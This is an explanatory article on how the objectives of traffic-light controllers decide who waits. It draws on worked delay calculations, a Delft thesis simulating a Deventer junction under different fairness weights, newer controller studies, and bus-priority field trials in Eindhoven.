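# Value choices in the objectives of systems trained on physical sensor data

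## How an objective decides who waits, even when the data are perfect

Many automated systems act on measurements of the physical world. Traffic lights respond to wire loops in the road, navigation apps to the movement of phones, and weather models to readings of temperature, wind and pressure. In most of these systems, sensors measure something, a model or controller estimates what will happen next, and the system chooses an action according to an objective. The objective is the quantity that designers train or program the system to maximize or minimize, such as the total time vehicles spend at a red light.

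These systems rarely come up in debates about algorithmic bias. In *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) observed that fairness research had concentrated on systems that use a person's data to make a decision about that person, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Such data can carry old prejudice into new decisions. A vehicle count seems free of that prejudice, because the loop in the road detects metal regardless of who is driving, and anyone can check the count from the kerb. But even an exact count of the cars on two roads does not settle which road should get the green light, or for how long.

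### From detector to green light

Some of these systems are trained models, and others are controllers that engineers programmed by hand to optimise on live readings. SCOOT and SCATS, two of the most established traffic light controllers, are programmed by hand. According to Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *FairSCOSCA*, SCOOT runs in more than 350 cities and SCATS in 216, and together they control over 60,000 intersections. The vendors keep the exact workings secret, so Riehl and colleagues pieced the method together from documentation and earlier studies.

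After every cycle (one full round of the lights), the controller calculates each lane's degree of saturation, roughly the share of its green time that traffic used. It gives the direction with the highest saturation more green time in the next cycle, up to a fixed maximum. Every fifth cycle, a second routine lengthens the whole cycle if the saturation of the busiest lane in the network is above 0.925, and shortens it if that figure is below 0.875. A third routine staggers the greens from junction to junction so that traffic from the most congested stretch meets a run of green lights. None of these routines uses anyone's waiting time. Riehl and colleagues conclude that a controller built for efficiency alone systematically penalises side roads with few vehicles.

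A controller can instead learn its timings through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the actions are extending or changing a green phase, and the reward is based on delay, throughput or queue length. In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Poudel, Wang and colleagues trained such a controller for eight signals along a road through a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina. They took pedestrian numbers from the campus Wi-Fi logs and vehicle numbers from 21 minutes of video. In simulation at twice the observed demand, replacing fixed timings with the controller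 cut the average wait from 42.6 to 20.5 seconds per vehicle and from 6.0 to 2.0 seconds per pedestrian.

That program learned when to switch the lights, but its designers wrote the reward it learned from. The reward determines the timing, as the green-time rule does in SCATS, so a different reward would produce different timing from the same readings.

### Four choices that measurement leaves open

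In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023), Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum find value judgements in every part of an optimisation problem, including the parts that look purely technical. For systems that run on sensor data, the choices that matter most are what the objective counts, which people and places it counts, how it weights them, and what constraints apply.

It is not always obvious what an objective should count. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the same traffic model will suggest different routes depending on whether the algorithm minimises arrival time or fuel. Often designers cannot count what they care about and use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *No computation without representation* (2020) recounts the best-known case of a proxy going wrong, in which a commercial algorithm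 in American health care used the cost of care in place of health. At the same risk score, black patients were considerably sicker than white ones. Traffic lights have milder proxies. The most common is queue length, which treats five cars the same whether they have just arrived or have waited through two red lights.

Cabrejas Egea (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, compared many such quantities, including time spent stopped, average speed, queue length and throughput, at one simulated junction in Greater Manchester with the same realistic sensors throughout. He ranked them by total waiting time, which is a sensible measure but also another choice about what counts.

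An objective's scope is the set of people, places and times it counts. This choice is the easiest to overlook, because leaving something out produces no error message. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 recent papers on trained control of several junctions at once, and found two that counted pedestrians or any other mode besides vehicles in the reward. When the reward leaves out people on foot, they become non-users, people whom a system affects but was not built to serve. Scope can also shrink during what looks like data cleaning. Poudel and colleagues did count pedestrians, but they wanted typical campus travel, so they dropped everyone the Wi-Fi network had detected on fewer than three days a month, about 12% of the dataset. That filter can exclude visitors, who also use the crossings.

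A weight is the number that sets how much one person, vehicle, place or effect counts in the objective. Leaving weights out is also a choice. *Optimal capacity allocation for heavy-traffic fixed-cycle traffic-light queues and intersections* (2021) notes that the classic method for timing lights, published by the engineer F. V. Webster in 1958, has no weights. Every vehicle therefore counts the same. This gives vehicle delay, the total waiting time over all vehicles, in which a full bus counts as much as a car with one occupant. Person delay adds up waiting time over people instead, so each vehicle counts in proportion to its number of occupants. A road loop cannot count occupants. *A Max Pressure Algorithm for Traffic Signals Considering Pedestrian Queues* (2024) has to assume 1.3 people per vehicle to compute person delay. Zhang and colleagues list ways of measuring the real figure, such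 as passenger counts on buses and Bluetooth scanners for pedestrians, but a city is unlikely to install these unless it has already decided to count people.

Constants that look like technical details can also act as weights. The reward in Poudel and colleagues' controller multiplies the number waiting by the longest wait, then divides the product by 8 for vehicles and by 10 for pedestrians. It takes the exponential of the result, so the penalty rises steeply as queues and waits grow. If the product is 40 per approach for both groups, the penalty is e⁵, about 148, for vehicles and e⁴, about 55, for pedestrians. Poudel and colleagues describe the 8 and the 10 as "empirically chosen". Both groups waited far less than under fixed timings, but the two constants helped determine how much each group gained.

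Lastly, the system must respect constraints whatever its objective, such as the maximum green in SCATS. The Dutch city of Eindhoven has written several into public policy. Its *Nota Verkeerslichten 2024* (Gemeente Eindhoven, 2024) sets a maximum wait at every traffic light for each mode of transport present there. Where the city cannot meet all its aims at once, it ranks the modes by priority, and the ranking differs inside, on and outside the ring road. Laufer and colleagues warn that constraints protect people only up to the limit. Once a constraint is met, doing better than the limit earns the optimiser no reward, and the best solution by its objective tends to lie exactly on the limit.

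The alternative is to put fairness into the objective itself. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025), which simulates automated vehicles mixed with ordinary traffic, a penalty on uneven queues sharply cut the longest waits, while average waits were no longer than under an efficiency-focused controller. Fairness can be improved without losing efficiency when the controller being replaced was some way from its own optimum, but a controller already at that optimum can become fairer only by giving up some efficiency.

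### What a data review looks at

A data review checks whether training or input data are accurate, complete and representative. Battelle's *Traffic Data Quality Measurement* (2004), written for the US Federal Highway Administration, set out six measures for road traffic data. Accuracy is agreement with a source assumed to be correct. Completeness is the share of expected values that are present, and validity is the share that pass acceptance checks. The others are timeliness, coverage and accessibility (how easily users can retrieve the data). These measures matter because a failed loop detector on a side road can leave drivers there waiting at red for no reason.

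Coverage is the data quality measure closest to a question about people. Battelle defines it as how accurately a sample represents "the whole of that which is to be measured". Someone has to define that whole before coverage can be checked. If the whole is defined as all vehicles, loops that detect every vehicle on both roads have perfect coverage, even though the dataset contains no pedestrians.

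Dutch public bodies describe their algorithms in the national Algorithm Register, and the entries for smart traffic lights give an idea of what gets examined. The province of South Holland's entry, *(Intelligent) Traffic control installation (I-VRI)*, states that the algorithm determines how long each road user has to wait. The only impact assessment it lists concerns data protection, and the explanation covers whether position messages from phones and cars could identify a person. Amsterdam's entry, *Intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI)*, rates the city's lights, now out of use, as low-impact, although it explains that they could put some traffic flows before others. The fields for data and impact assessment are blank. *Intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI) and/or -VRI-ready*, an entry on lights that serve a business area near Eindhoven, also gives a low-impact rating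 and records that no assessment took place.

The Dutch data protection authority has examined these lights more closely. In a March 2024 letter, *Opvolging eerdere brief over VerkeersRegelInstallaties en mogelijke verwerking van persoonsgegevens* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024), it told the responsible minister that one municipality had been far from careful in using them. But the letter deals with the processing of personal data, which is what the authority oversees.

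South Holland's entry refers to a provincial framework that sets the priorities, and Eindhoven publishes its own, so it would be unfair to say that anyone is concealing them. But they belong to transport policy, where a reviewer of data quality or privacy has no particular reason to look. In *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report for the European Data Protection Board, Shrishak (2025) makes the general point that although much of the discussion of bias is about data, the choice of objective function can contribute to biased decisions even when the datasets are unbiased and properly sampled.

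Researchers have argued, sometimes bitterly, over where bias comes from. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper, attributes part of the quarrel to people talking past one another, and concludes that bias can arise in algorithm design and model building as well as in data. These sources are hard to separate in records about people but easy to separate at a road junction, where one can hold the data fixed and change only the objective.

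### One junction, three objectives

In a hypothetical example, two roads cross at traffic lights with a 90-second cycle. One road or the other has a green light for 80 seconds, and changeovers take the other 10. Each road has a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour, which means that one vehicle leaves every two seconds while a queue is moving off. The main road carries 600 cars an hour, and the side road carries 280 cars and 20 buses. A car holds 1.2 people on average, and a bus has 40 passengers. The detectors and passenger counts are exact.

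How long people wait follows from the first term of Webster's delay formula, the uniform delay:

d = r² / (2C(1 − y))

Here d is the average wait per vehicle in seconds, r the red time for that road, C the cycle length, and y the road's flow divided by its saturation flow. With steady arrivals, the first vehicle to stop waits for the whole red and the last to join the shrinking queue waits for almost nothing, so vehicles that stop wait r/2 on average, as in *Derivation of a Fundamental Diagram for Urban Traffic Flow* (2008). The share of vehicles that stop is r/(C(1 − y)), a little more than the red share of the cycle, because vehicles keep joining the queue for a while after the light turns green. Multiplying this share by r/2 gives the formula.

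On the main road y is 600/1,800, or one third, so the average wait is r²/120. On the side road y is one sixth, so the average wait is r²/150. Every second of green for one road is a second of red for the other. The two red times always add up to 100 seconds, and the only remaining choice is how to divide those seconds between the roads.

Total vehicle delay is each road's average wait multiplied by its vehicles per hour, summed over both roads. This comes to 5r² for the main road plus 2r² for the side road, where r is that road's red time in seconds. The total is smallest when the main road is red for 28.6 seconds and the side road for 71.4, which makes the average wait 6.8 seconds on the main road and 34.0 on the side road. Person delay uses people per hour instead of vehicles, with 720 on the main road and 1,136 on the side road, including 800 on buses. Minimising it changes the red times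 to 55.8 seconds for the main road and 44.2 for the side road, and the average waits to 25.9 and 13.0 seconds. A third objective, making the average wait the same on both roads, results in a wait of 18.6 seconds on each.

| Objective | Green, main / side (s) | Wait, main road (s) | Wait, side road (s) | Average per vehicle (s) | Average per person in a vehicle (s) | Pedestrian crossing main road (s) |
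|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least vehicle delay | 61.4 / 18.6 | 6.8 | 34.0 | 15.9 | 23.5 | 28.3 |
| Least person delay | 34.2 / 45.8 | 25.9 | 13.0 | 21.6 | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Equal waits | 42.8 / 37.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Least vehicle delay, no red above 60 s | 50.0 / 30.0 | 13.3 | 24.0 | 16.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 |

When the city switched its traffic lights from minimizing vehicle delay to minimizing person delay, delay per vehicle rose from 15.9 to 21.6 seconds, while delay per person fell from 23.5 to 18.0. Engineers using the same counts can therefore correctly report that the lights got worse or that they improved, depending on which measure they choose.

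Minimizing person delay is also open to complaint. A driver alone in a car waits 26 seconds on the main road but 13 on the side road, just because the side road carries buses.

The three objectives differ in how much weight they give a side-road vehicle relative to a main-road vehicle. Least vehicle delay gives it a weight of 1. Least person delay gives it a weight of about 3.2, because a side-road vehicle carries 3.8 people on average and a main-road car 1.2. A weight of about 2.2 produces equal waits. Detector readings, however precise, provide no evidence about which weight is correct.

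In the last row of the table, suppose the city still minimizes vehicle delay but forbids any red longer than 60 seconds. The side road's red falls from 71.4 seconds to exactly 60, the maximum allowed, as Laufer and colleagues would predict. The average vehicle waits one second longer, and the average person waits 3.6 seconds less. The same limit would change nothing if the city minimized person delay, because neither red reaches 60 seconds under that objective.

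The uniform term flatters all these results somewhat. It assumes perfectly regular arrivals, and Rouphail, Tarko and Li, in *Traffic Flow at Signalized Intersections*, consider models of this type suitable up to a flow of about half of capacity. In the example the side road reaches 81% of capacity under least vehicle delay, and the main road 88% under least person delay. Real arrivals come in bunches, so at those levels some vehicles would miss their green and wait for the next one. Webster's second term allows for this. Minimising the sum of the two terms gives about 13 seconds on the main road and 32 on the side road for least vehicle delay, against 24 and 20 for least person delay. The gap narrows, but the road that waits longer still depends on the objective. (The vehicle-delay split is then about 54 seconds of green to 26, close to the two-to-one ratio of the flows. Sharing out green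 in proportion to flow is Webster's own rule, as *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) sets it out.)

None of the three objectives counts pedestrians, but each still affects how long they wait. The usual formula for average pedestrian delay is (C − g)²/(2C), where g is the green time for walking. *Average Pedestrian Delay* in KHCMinR, a software version of the Korean highway capacity manual, uses it. If people may cross the main road throughout the side road's green, they wait an average of 28.3 seconds under least vehicle delay, 10.9 under least person delay and 15.5 under equal waits. People crossing the side road walk during the main road's green, so the order reverses, and they wait 4.5, 17.3 and 12.4 seconds respectively. Whether pedestrians as a whole gain from least person delay therefore depends on which road more of them want to cross, and the city in this example never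 collected that data.

Such gaps occur on real streets. Kittelson (2022), a transport engineering firm, describes junctions where vehicles wait 20 seconds on average and pedestrians 80, and notes that engineers often ignore pedestrian delay although it is easy to calculate. If the person-delay total includes 300 people an hour crossing the main road, the best main-road green drops from 34 seconds to about 29. That is too short to clear the 15 cars that arrive in each cycle, so the city would have to add a constraint to keep their queue from growing indefinitely.

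## A traffic light in Deventer: the same junction under different ideas of fairness

Junction A050 in Deventer, in the eastern Netherlands, joins a busy main road to two side roads, with crossings for cyclists and pedestrians. In the evening peak, the busiest direction carries about 1,400 vehicles an hour and the quietest about ten. In *Equity in traffic light control*, a 2021 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Hendriks simulated this junction under Flowtack, a commercial controller, keeping the traffic the same and changing the settings of the objective. The experiment resembles the worked example in the previous section, but uses a real controller and measured traffic flows.

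### Taking turns, or adding up delay

Most Dutch traffic lights work in a cycle. CCOL, which Hendriks takes as the typical case, serves conflicting directions in a fixed order. Detectors in the road let it extend a green while vehicles keep arriving, end it early when no more arrive, or skip a direction where nobody is waiting. A maximum green time limits how long a busy direction stays green, and Dutch practice limits the cycle to 120 seconds. A driver alone on a side road therefore gets a green within one cycle.

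Flowtack, from the engineering firm Royal HaskoningDHV, has no cycle. About once a second it predicts traffic in every direction over roughly the next 400 seconds, tries between 100 and 30,000 plans of reds and greens, and uses the one with the least total weighted waiting time. It can alternate between two directions while a third stays red, if that gives the lowest total.

Hendriks warns that, without further rules, the best plan could be to keep a single driver waiting on a side road until rush hour is over. If all waiting counts equally, each further second at the red light adds one vehicle-second to the total. The time the driver has already waited doesn't affect which plan is best, because no plan can undo it.

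Suppose that letting the driver out means stopping one main-road lane for 15 seconds. If that lane is running at half its saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour, the stop adds about 56 vehicle-seconds of delay, and the driver soon gets a green. At 95% of saturation flow, the queue takes nearly five minutes to clear and the delay is about 1,070 vehicle-seconds. Leaving the driver at red for the whole 400-second horizon adds only 400, so the controller keeps the driver waiting. It repeats the comparison every second and gets the same result until main-road traffic eases a little, even if every detector is working.

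### Weights for time, type and direction

Flowtack's designers added weights to prevent such waits. Hendriks writes the objective as

J = min Σᵢ Σₙ β · f(wᵢ(n)) · (wᵢ(n) − wᵢ(n−1))

where the minimum is over all candidate plans. Here wᵢ(n) is the time that road user i has waited by step n, so the last bracket is the waiting added during that step, which lasts about 0.2 seconds. The function f sets how much a second counts after a given wait, and β is a multiplier that depends on the type of road user and the direction.

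The standard f is shaped like a bathtub. Each second counts as 1 at first, much less once a vehicle has just stopped, then 1 again, and 10 after 100 seconds. Because of the dip, holding a standing vehicle a little longer counts less than stopping a moving one, which reduces stops and keeps the lights from flickering between red and green. The jump at 100 seconds works as a soft limit. In the example above, 400 seconds at red would now count as about 3,100, ignoring the dip, so the lone driver gets a green even when the main road is nearly full.

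The multipliers by type are 1 for cars and lorries, 2 for cyclists, 4 for pedestrians, and far higher for buses and emergency vehicles. Hendriks explains the 4 as a correction for poor detection rather than a preference for walking, because a push-button registers that someone is waiting but not how many people are.

Deventer's values for directions were 1.5 for a quiet side road, 1.2 for the main cycle path and 0.8 for traffic that conflicts with that path. Some of these numbers reflect policy and others compensate for what the sensors miss, but they all enter the formula in the same way.

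### Average, Gini and longest wait

Hendriks judges the settings by three measures of delay and pairs each with an ethical theory. Average delay represents utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total good. The Gini coefficient of delay represents egalitarianism. The longest delay represents sufficientarianism, the view that everyone should have enough and that inequality beyond that point does not matter.

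To calculate the Gini coefficient, one ranks road users from the shortest wait to the longest and plots the share of total waiting time that falls on the first 10%, the first 20% and so on. If everyone waits equally long, the plot is a straight diagonal. Otherwise it lies below the diagonal, and the coefficient is the area between the two lines divided by the area under the diagonal. The coefficient is 0 when all waits are equal and approaches 1 when one person does all the waiting.

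Four drivers who wait 0, 0, 10 and 30 seconds have a Gini coefficient of 0.63. If the lights hold each driver for another 20 seconds, the coefficient falls to 0.21, although nobody has gained. Hendriks notes that this makes traffic jams look very egalitarian, and so reads the Gini coefficient only alongside the other two numbers.

Some of these objectives match their paired ethical theories better than others. Average delay suits a utilitarian if one person waiting 100 seconds is as bad as ten people waiting 10 seconds each. Mobility experts at Royal HaskoningDHV told Hendriks that people generally perceive long delays as longer than they are. If so, a utilitarian who counts annoyance instead of seconds would also want a weight that rises with waiting time, so using such a weight doesn't show that an objective is egalitarian.

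The Gini coefficient fits egalitarianism less well. Hendriks explains egalitarianism largely through the philosopher John Rawls, whose principle is to do as much as possible for the worst off. The coefficient can improve even when the worst off wait longer, as in the example of the four drivers. Longest delay is much closer to Rawls's principle, and Riehl and colleagues pair the two in their work on SCOOT and SCATS.

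Sufficientarianism requires a threshold, which Hendriks deliberately leaves open. If 120 seconds is an acceptable wait, cutting the longest wait from 117 to 81 seconds achieves nothing for a sufficientarian. If the limit is 60 seconds, a sufficientarian wants to know how many people wait longer than that, which can't be determined from the longest wait alone.

### Half an hour in Deventer, simulated

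The experiments ran in Aimsun, a traffic simulator, with average working-day flows from March 2019. Each run covered 17:00 to 17:30 and about 1,680 road users, including cyclists and pedestrians. The reference setting used the bathtub curve, the usual multipliers by type and no multipliers by direction. Hendriks repeated most settings five times and the reference six, because varying delays in the internet link between simulator and controller changed the results. All runs used the same simulated arrivals, so the spread between them does not show how the settings would perform on a different evening.

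| Setting | Average delay (s) | Gini | Longest delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 12.5 | 0.74 | 116.5 |
| Deventer's own settings | 12.5 | 0.74 | 106.9 |
| Weight rises steadily with waiting | 12.3 | 0.72 | 94.1 |
| Bathtub with a gentler rise | 12.9 | 0.74 | 105.5 |
| Constant weight | 13.0 | 0.76 | 157.5 |
| Weight falls with waiting (three runs) | 14.6 | 0.82 | 586.7 |
| New multipliers for cyclists and pedestrians | 12.9 | 0.74 | 115.7 |
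| Direction multipliers: number of conflicts | 12.8 | 0.75 | 122.2 |
| Direction multipliers: traffic ratio | 29.7 | 0.61 | 127.0 |
| Direction multipliers: square root of ratio | 14.3 | 0.67 | 98.4 |
| Rising weight and square root combined | 13.5 | 0.66 | 81.3 |

Hendriks recommends the combination in the last row, which adds one second to the average wait and takes 35 seconds off the longest, compared with the reference. Each direction's multiplier is based on the number of road users on conflicting directions divided by the number on directions that can share its green, including the direction itself. For one direction at the quiet side road, this ratio was 1,566 to 114, or 13.7. With multipliers that large, the lights stopped everyone else whenever a single vehicle appeared, so Hendriks took square roots as a practical fix with no basis in ethical theory, reducing 13.7 to 3.7.

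The unsoftened ratio is a real case of the problem with the four drivers. It has the lowest Gini coefficient in the table, but the average wait more than doubled and the longest wait also rose. The rising weight has the lowest average wait and the combination has the lowest maximum wait, so a different option is best on each of the three measures.

The constant weight produced an average delay half a second longer than the reference, although it should have produced the lowest, since it makes the objective plain total delay. Hendriks explains that without the dip the lights switched more often, and every switch takes up time for yellow and clearance. The rising weight kept the dip and did slightly better than the reference on all three measures, although the improvement in average delay is smaller than the variation between runs.

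The longest wait in any constant-weight run was 174 seconds, so nobody waited through the rush hour. These runs hardly test the warning about the lone driver, though, because Hendriks had set the weight to jump to 20 after 180 seconds to avoid triggering a reset, and a controller that plans 400 seconds ahead takes that jump into account well before it happens. The falling weight, which Hendriks included as a deliberately bad design, better shows how long waits can get. In one half-hour run with it, somebody waited more than eleven minutes.

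An extra second for each of 1,680 road users adds up to 28 minutes of waiting per half-hour, while the longest delay is one person's in each run. Others on the quiet roads presumably gained too, but the results for the combination do not separate side roads from the main road, or pedestrians from drivers. The lack of separate results matters because the formula cut the weights of all four pedestrian directions to between 0.1 and 0.8 of their previous values, on the grounds that people crossing there face relatively little conflicting traffic.

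A separate experiment compared types of road user. Under the reference settings, pedestrians made up 2.9% of road users and bore 4.2% of the delay, while cyclists made up 13.5% and bore 5.3%. Hendriks raised the pedestrian multiplier from 4 to 5.8 and cut the cyclist multiplier from 2 to 0.8. The pedestrians' share of the delay fell to 3.8% and the cyclists' rose to 6.3%. Cyclists still had much less delay than average, even though they now had a lower weight than cars. Their main route crosses only side-road traffic, so the junction's layout protected them from delay more than the multiplier did.

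For validation, Hendriks applied the same method to a junction layout from the port of Rotterdam, with 3,600 cars an hour and no cyclists or pedestrians. Each entry in the table compares the reference with the combined settings.

| Traffic across directions | Average delay (s) | Gini | Longest delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 24.9 → 25.5 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 100.2 → 111.8 |
| Somewhat unequal | 26.7 → 26.7 | 0.61 → 0.56 | 134.3 → 120.1 |
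| Very unequal, as in Deventer | 12.8 → 15.4 | 0.78 → 0.64 | 118.6 → 93.3 |

With equal traffic, the run data show that the longest wait rose, although Hendriks at one point describes a 12-second improvement. A later passage attributes the rise to the loss of the sharp jump at 100 seconds. In the middle case, most of the improvement in the longest wait comes from a single reference run with a wait of 183 seconds. The last case repeats the Deventer pattern with a worse trade-off, adding about 2.5 seconds to the average wait and taking 25 off the longest.

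Hendriks did not simulate CCOL, but classed it as relatively egalitarian, and Flowtack as relatively utilitarian, based on their design rules. A 2020 evaluation by Willekens, which Hendriks cites, gives some evidence against that classification. Using real traffic data from three junctions in Deventer, Willekens found that Flowtack had lower total, average and maximum delay than CCOL. Guaranteeing a turn in every cycle evidently does not always minimise the maximum delay.

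### Newer controllers, other meanings of fairness

Researchers have since designed other adaptive and learned controllers to account for fairness or pedestrians, and they define fairness in different ways. Three such projects from 2025 and 2026 have so far produced results only in simulation.

Riehl and colleagues propose FairSCOSCA, an add-on to SCOOT and SCATS with two variants. The first changes the rule that gives extra green time to the most saturated direction. It subtracts a penalty that grows exponentially with the accumulated waiting time on opposing roads. The penalty can cancel the extra green time but cannot shorten the existing green time. The second acts when a vehicle reaches a red light with a long wait ahead. It ends the current green a few seconds early and gives those seconds back in the next cycle.

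Riehl and colleagues tested both on a model of five junctions in Esslingen, Germany, with traffic from an afternoon peak in March 2024. They tuned the control parameters for the lowest average delay, then ran each controller 20 times. Their baselines were a reconstruction of SCOOT and SCATS, a fixed cycle, and Max-Pressure, which responds to the current queues.

| Controller | Average delay (s) | Gini | Longest delay (s) | Total travel time (h) | Vehicles served |
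|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOOT/SCATS | 127.3 | 0.509 | 878 | 326 | 12,135 |
| With waiting-time penalty | 114.3 | 0.499 | 852 | 314 | 12,470 |
| With early end of green | 128.6 | 0.496 | 808 | 331 | 12,191 |
| Max-Pressure | 145.1 | 0.577 | 1,247 | 329 | 10,438 |
| Fixed cycle | 324.8 | 0.641 | 2,677 | 411 | 7,462 |

The Gini coefficient improved by only about 0.01 over SCOOT and SCATS. The improvements in the longest delay were 26 and 70 seconds, but the baseline's longest delay has a standard deviation of 323 seconds between runs. The clearest gain was in average delay, which fell by 13 seconds with the waiting-time penalty. Although the fixed cycle gives every direction a turn, it did worst on every measure because a turn is of little use to a driver whose queue does not clear. Its longest delay was 45 minutes.

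It is harder to tell whether side roads gained relative to the main road. With the penalty, median delay fell from 138 to 129 seconds for vehicles from side roads and from 115 to 98 seconds for those from the main road, so the gap widened. A second breakdown in the same paper shows the gap in average delay shrinking from 6 seconds to under 2, but it also shows both groups waiting longer than before, which contradicts the fall in the overall average.

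The labels also differ from Hendriks's. Riehl and colleagues use average delay as the measure of the economist John Harsanyi's ethics and reserve total travel time for utilitarianism. If the number of travellers is fixed, the average and total of the same quantity always rank controllers the same way. In Esslingen the number was not fixed. Max-Pressure had a slightly lower total travel time than the early-ending variant, but it served about 1,750 fewer vehicles, and letting fewer people through can itself lower the total.

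Zhang and colleagues use "equity" differently, to mean that everyone counts equally, including pedestrians. Their learned controller for three junctions in Melbourne minimises total person delay, an objective Hendriks would classify as utilitarian. They do not report a Gini coefficient or the longest individual wait.

In off-peak traffic, their controller reduced delay to 87 seconds per person, compared with 138 under fixed timings from Webster's formula and 99 under the best learned controller of a different design. Pedestrians waited 77 seconds on average, compared with 317 under Webster's timings and 46 under CMRM, another learned controller. But CMRM delayed vehicles longer, by 156 seconds each, compared with 98 under their controller.

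In all six scenarios with pedestrians, at least one rival controller made them wait less than Zhang and colleagues' controller did. In each of the three scenarios where Zhang and colleagues tried removing their controller's main technical innovation, total delay rose but pedestrians waited less. They attribute this to the much larger number of people in vehicles. Counting each person once favours the larger group whenever the two compete for green time.

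Poudel and colleagues aim at efficiency for drivers and pedestrians together, measured by average and total waits. Their campus controller in Charlotte multiplies the number waiting by the longest wait. It clearly beat fixed timings, but those assume signals at all eight locations, and seven of these are mid-block crossings that have no signals today, where drivers must give way to pedestrians. Compared with a simulation of the current unsignalised crossings, the controller kept pedestrian waits about the same or slightly shorter and cut vehicle waits by about 20% at high demand. The signals also separate cars from people, whereas the unsignalised version produced up to 28 conflicts on average at high volumes.

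These objectives can disagree even about two short queues. Suppose one driver has waited 60 seconds on one road, six drivers have each waited 10 seconds on another, and all seven are alone in their cars. Zhang and colleagues' reward penalizes each further second of the longer queue six times as heavily as one of the shorter queue. The waiting-time terms of Poudel and colleagues and of FairSCOSCA's first variant equal 60 for each road, so the roads tie. Under Hendriks's rising weight, the single driver's next second counts 5.5 and the other six drivers' next seconds count 0.3 each, or 1.8 in total, so the single driver outweighs them by about three to one.

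## Bus priority: what field trials show about who gains and who pays

A full bus has little weight in vehicle delay. Many cities correct for this with transit signal priority, which changes a traffic light's timing to let an approaching bus or tram through sooner. Flowtack, the controller in Deventer, does this by giving buses a high multiplier in its objective. Many other schemes keep the ordinary timing and add an exception that an approaching bus triggers. Engineers have tested several of these on real streets by switching priority on and off, so there are measured as well as simulated waits for the people who gained time and for some of those who may have lost it.

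### How a traffic light makes way for a bus

Suppose a road used by buses has a green light for 40 seconds of a 90-second cycle and a red light for the other 50. The controller estimates when a bus will reach the stop line, using a detector in the road or the position that the bus transmits. If the bus is due 5 seconds after the green would normally end, the controller can hold the green until the bus has passed, which is called a green extension. The bus avoids a 45-second wait, and traffic on the other road waits 5 seconds longer.

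If the bus will arrive later in the red, the controller can use early green, ending the conflicting greens ahead of time. It must still let those greens run for their minimum length and let pedestrians finish crossing. Bringing the green forward by 10 seconds saves the bus 10 seconds at most. A green extension saves a lot of time for the few buses that arrive at the right moment, while early green saves a little for many more. Figliozzi and Feng (2014), in *Modeling and Analyzing the Impact of Advanced Technologies on Transit Performance Measures*, calculated that on a street in Portland, Oregon, a bus arriving at a random point in the cycle had about a 6% chance of being able to use an extension and about a 30% chance of being able to use early green.

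Phase rotation changes the order of the greens. If left-turning traffic normally goes before through traffic, the controller lets it go afterwards when that helps the bus. Every direction keeps its turn, although some wait longer for it. Phase insertion adds a short green just for buses, which can start at several points in the cycle, but only when the controller detects a bus.

Ordinary signal timing can also favour buses without detecting them. Wilson (2006), in lecture slides from MIT, calls this passive priority and gives short cycles as an example, adding that they help pedestrians too. Engineers can also stagger the green lights along a street to match the pace of a bus that stops for passengers.

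How well the tactics work depends partly on warning time. Furth, Saeidi-Razavi and colleagues (2025), in *TSP-Friendly Underlying Traffic Signal Control*, explain that a bus stop just before a junction leaves only 3 or 4 seconds of warning, and a green extension cannot be longer than the warning. Cutting a side road's green short also leaves a queue there after the bus has gone. Some controllers let that road's next green run until the queue clears, but many American ones must first resynchronise with neighbouring junctions. Engineers often limit the disruption by keeping extensions short or by refusing further requests for several minutes.

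Finally, someone has to decide which buses qualify. Absolute priority responds to every bus, while conditional priority responds only to buses that meet some condition, usually running late. The condition acts as a weight that is either zero or high. If it depends only on lateness, a late bus carrying three people gets priority even though a punctual bus carrying sixty does not.

### Three days in Eindhoven

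*Conditional Bus Priority at Signalized Intersections* (Furth and Muller, 2000) compared absolute, conditional and no priority on the streets of Eindhoven. The US Department of Transportation's summary, *When conditional priority was deployed in Eindhoven, the Netherlands* (2000), describes the test design. For three days, video cameras on four utility poles covered the busiest junction on the bus route, and observers took notes by hand. For general traffic, delay was the extra time a vehicle took to cross the junction compared with a typical unimpeded vehicle. On-board computers measured bus delay as time spent standing still or moving at less than 5 km/h, excluding time at bus stops.

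Without priority, buses lost 27 seconds on average. Absolute priority cut this to 3 seconds, and 90% of buses had no delay. But during the three busiest hours, it added 40 seconds of delay per vehicle for traffic as a whole. With conditional priority, general traffic was almost unchanged, bus delay was between 3 and 27 seconds, and 74% of the late buses had no delay.

Furth and Muller's figures allow a rough break-even in person delay. For every 1,000 cars with 1.2 people in each, absolute priority costs

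1,000 × 1.2 × 40 = 48,000 person-seconds.

Each bus passenger gains 24 seconds, so offsetting the 48,000 person-seconds lost per 1,000 cars would take 48,000 / 24 = 2,000 bus passengers, or 50 buses carrying 40 passengers each. The hypothetical junction used earlier to compare objectives had 880 cars and 20 such buses an hour. With Eindhoven's delays, car occupants there would lose about 42,000 person-seconds an hour and bus passengers would gain about 19,000. A city could still choose absolute priority there, but only by valuing a bus passenger's second at more than twice a car occupant's.

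The break-even is specific to a busy junction at peak time. Where the other roads have spare green time, interrupting them causes much less delay, as the Deventer example of the lone driver showed. The calculation also leaves out pedestrians and the benefit to people further along the route whose bus arrives on time. Each setting was tested for roughly one day, so an unusual day could have changed the 40-second figure considerably, though probably not enough for 800 bus passengers to outweigh 880 cars.

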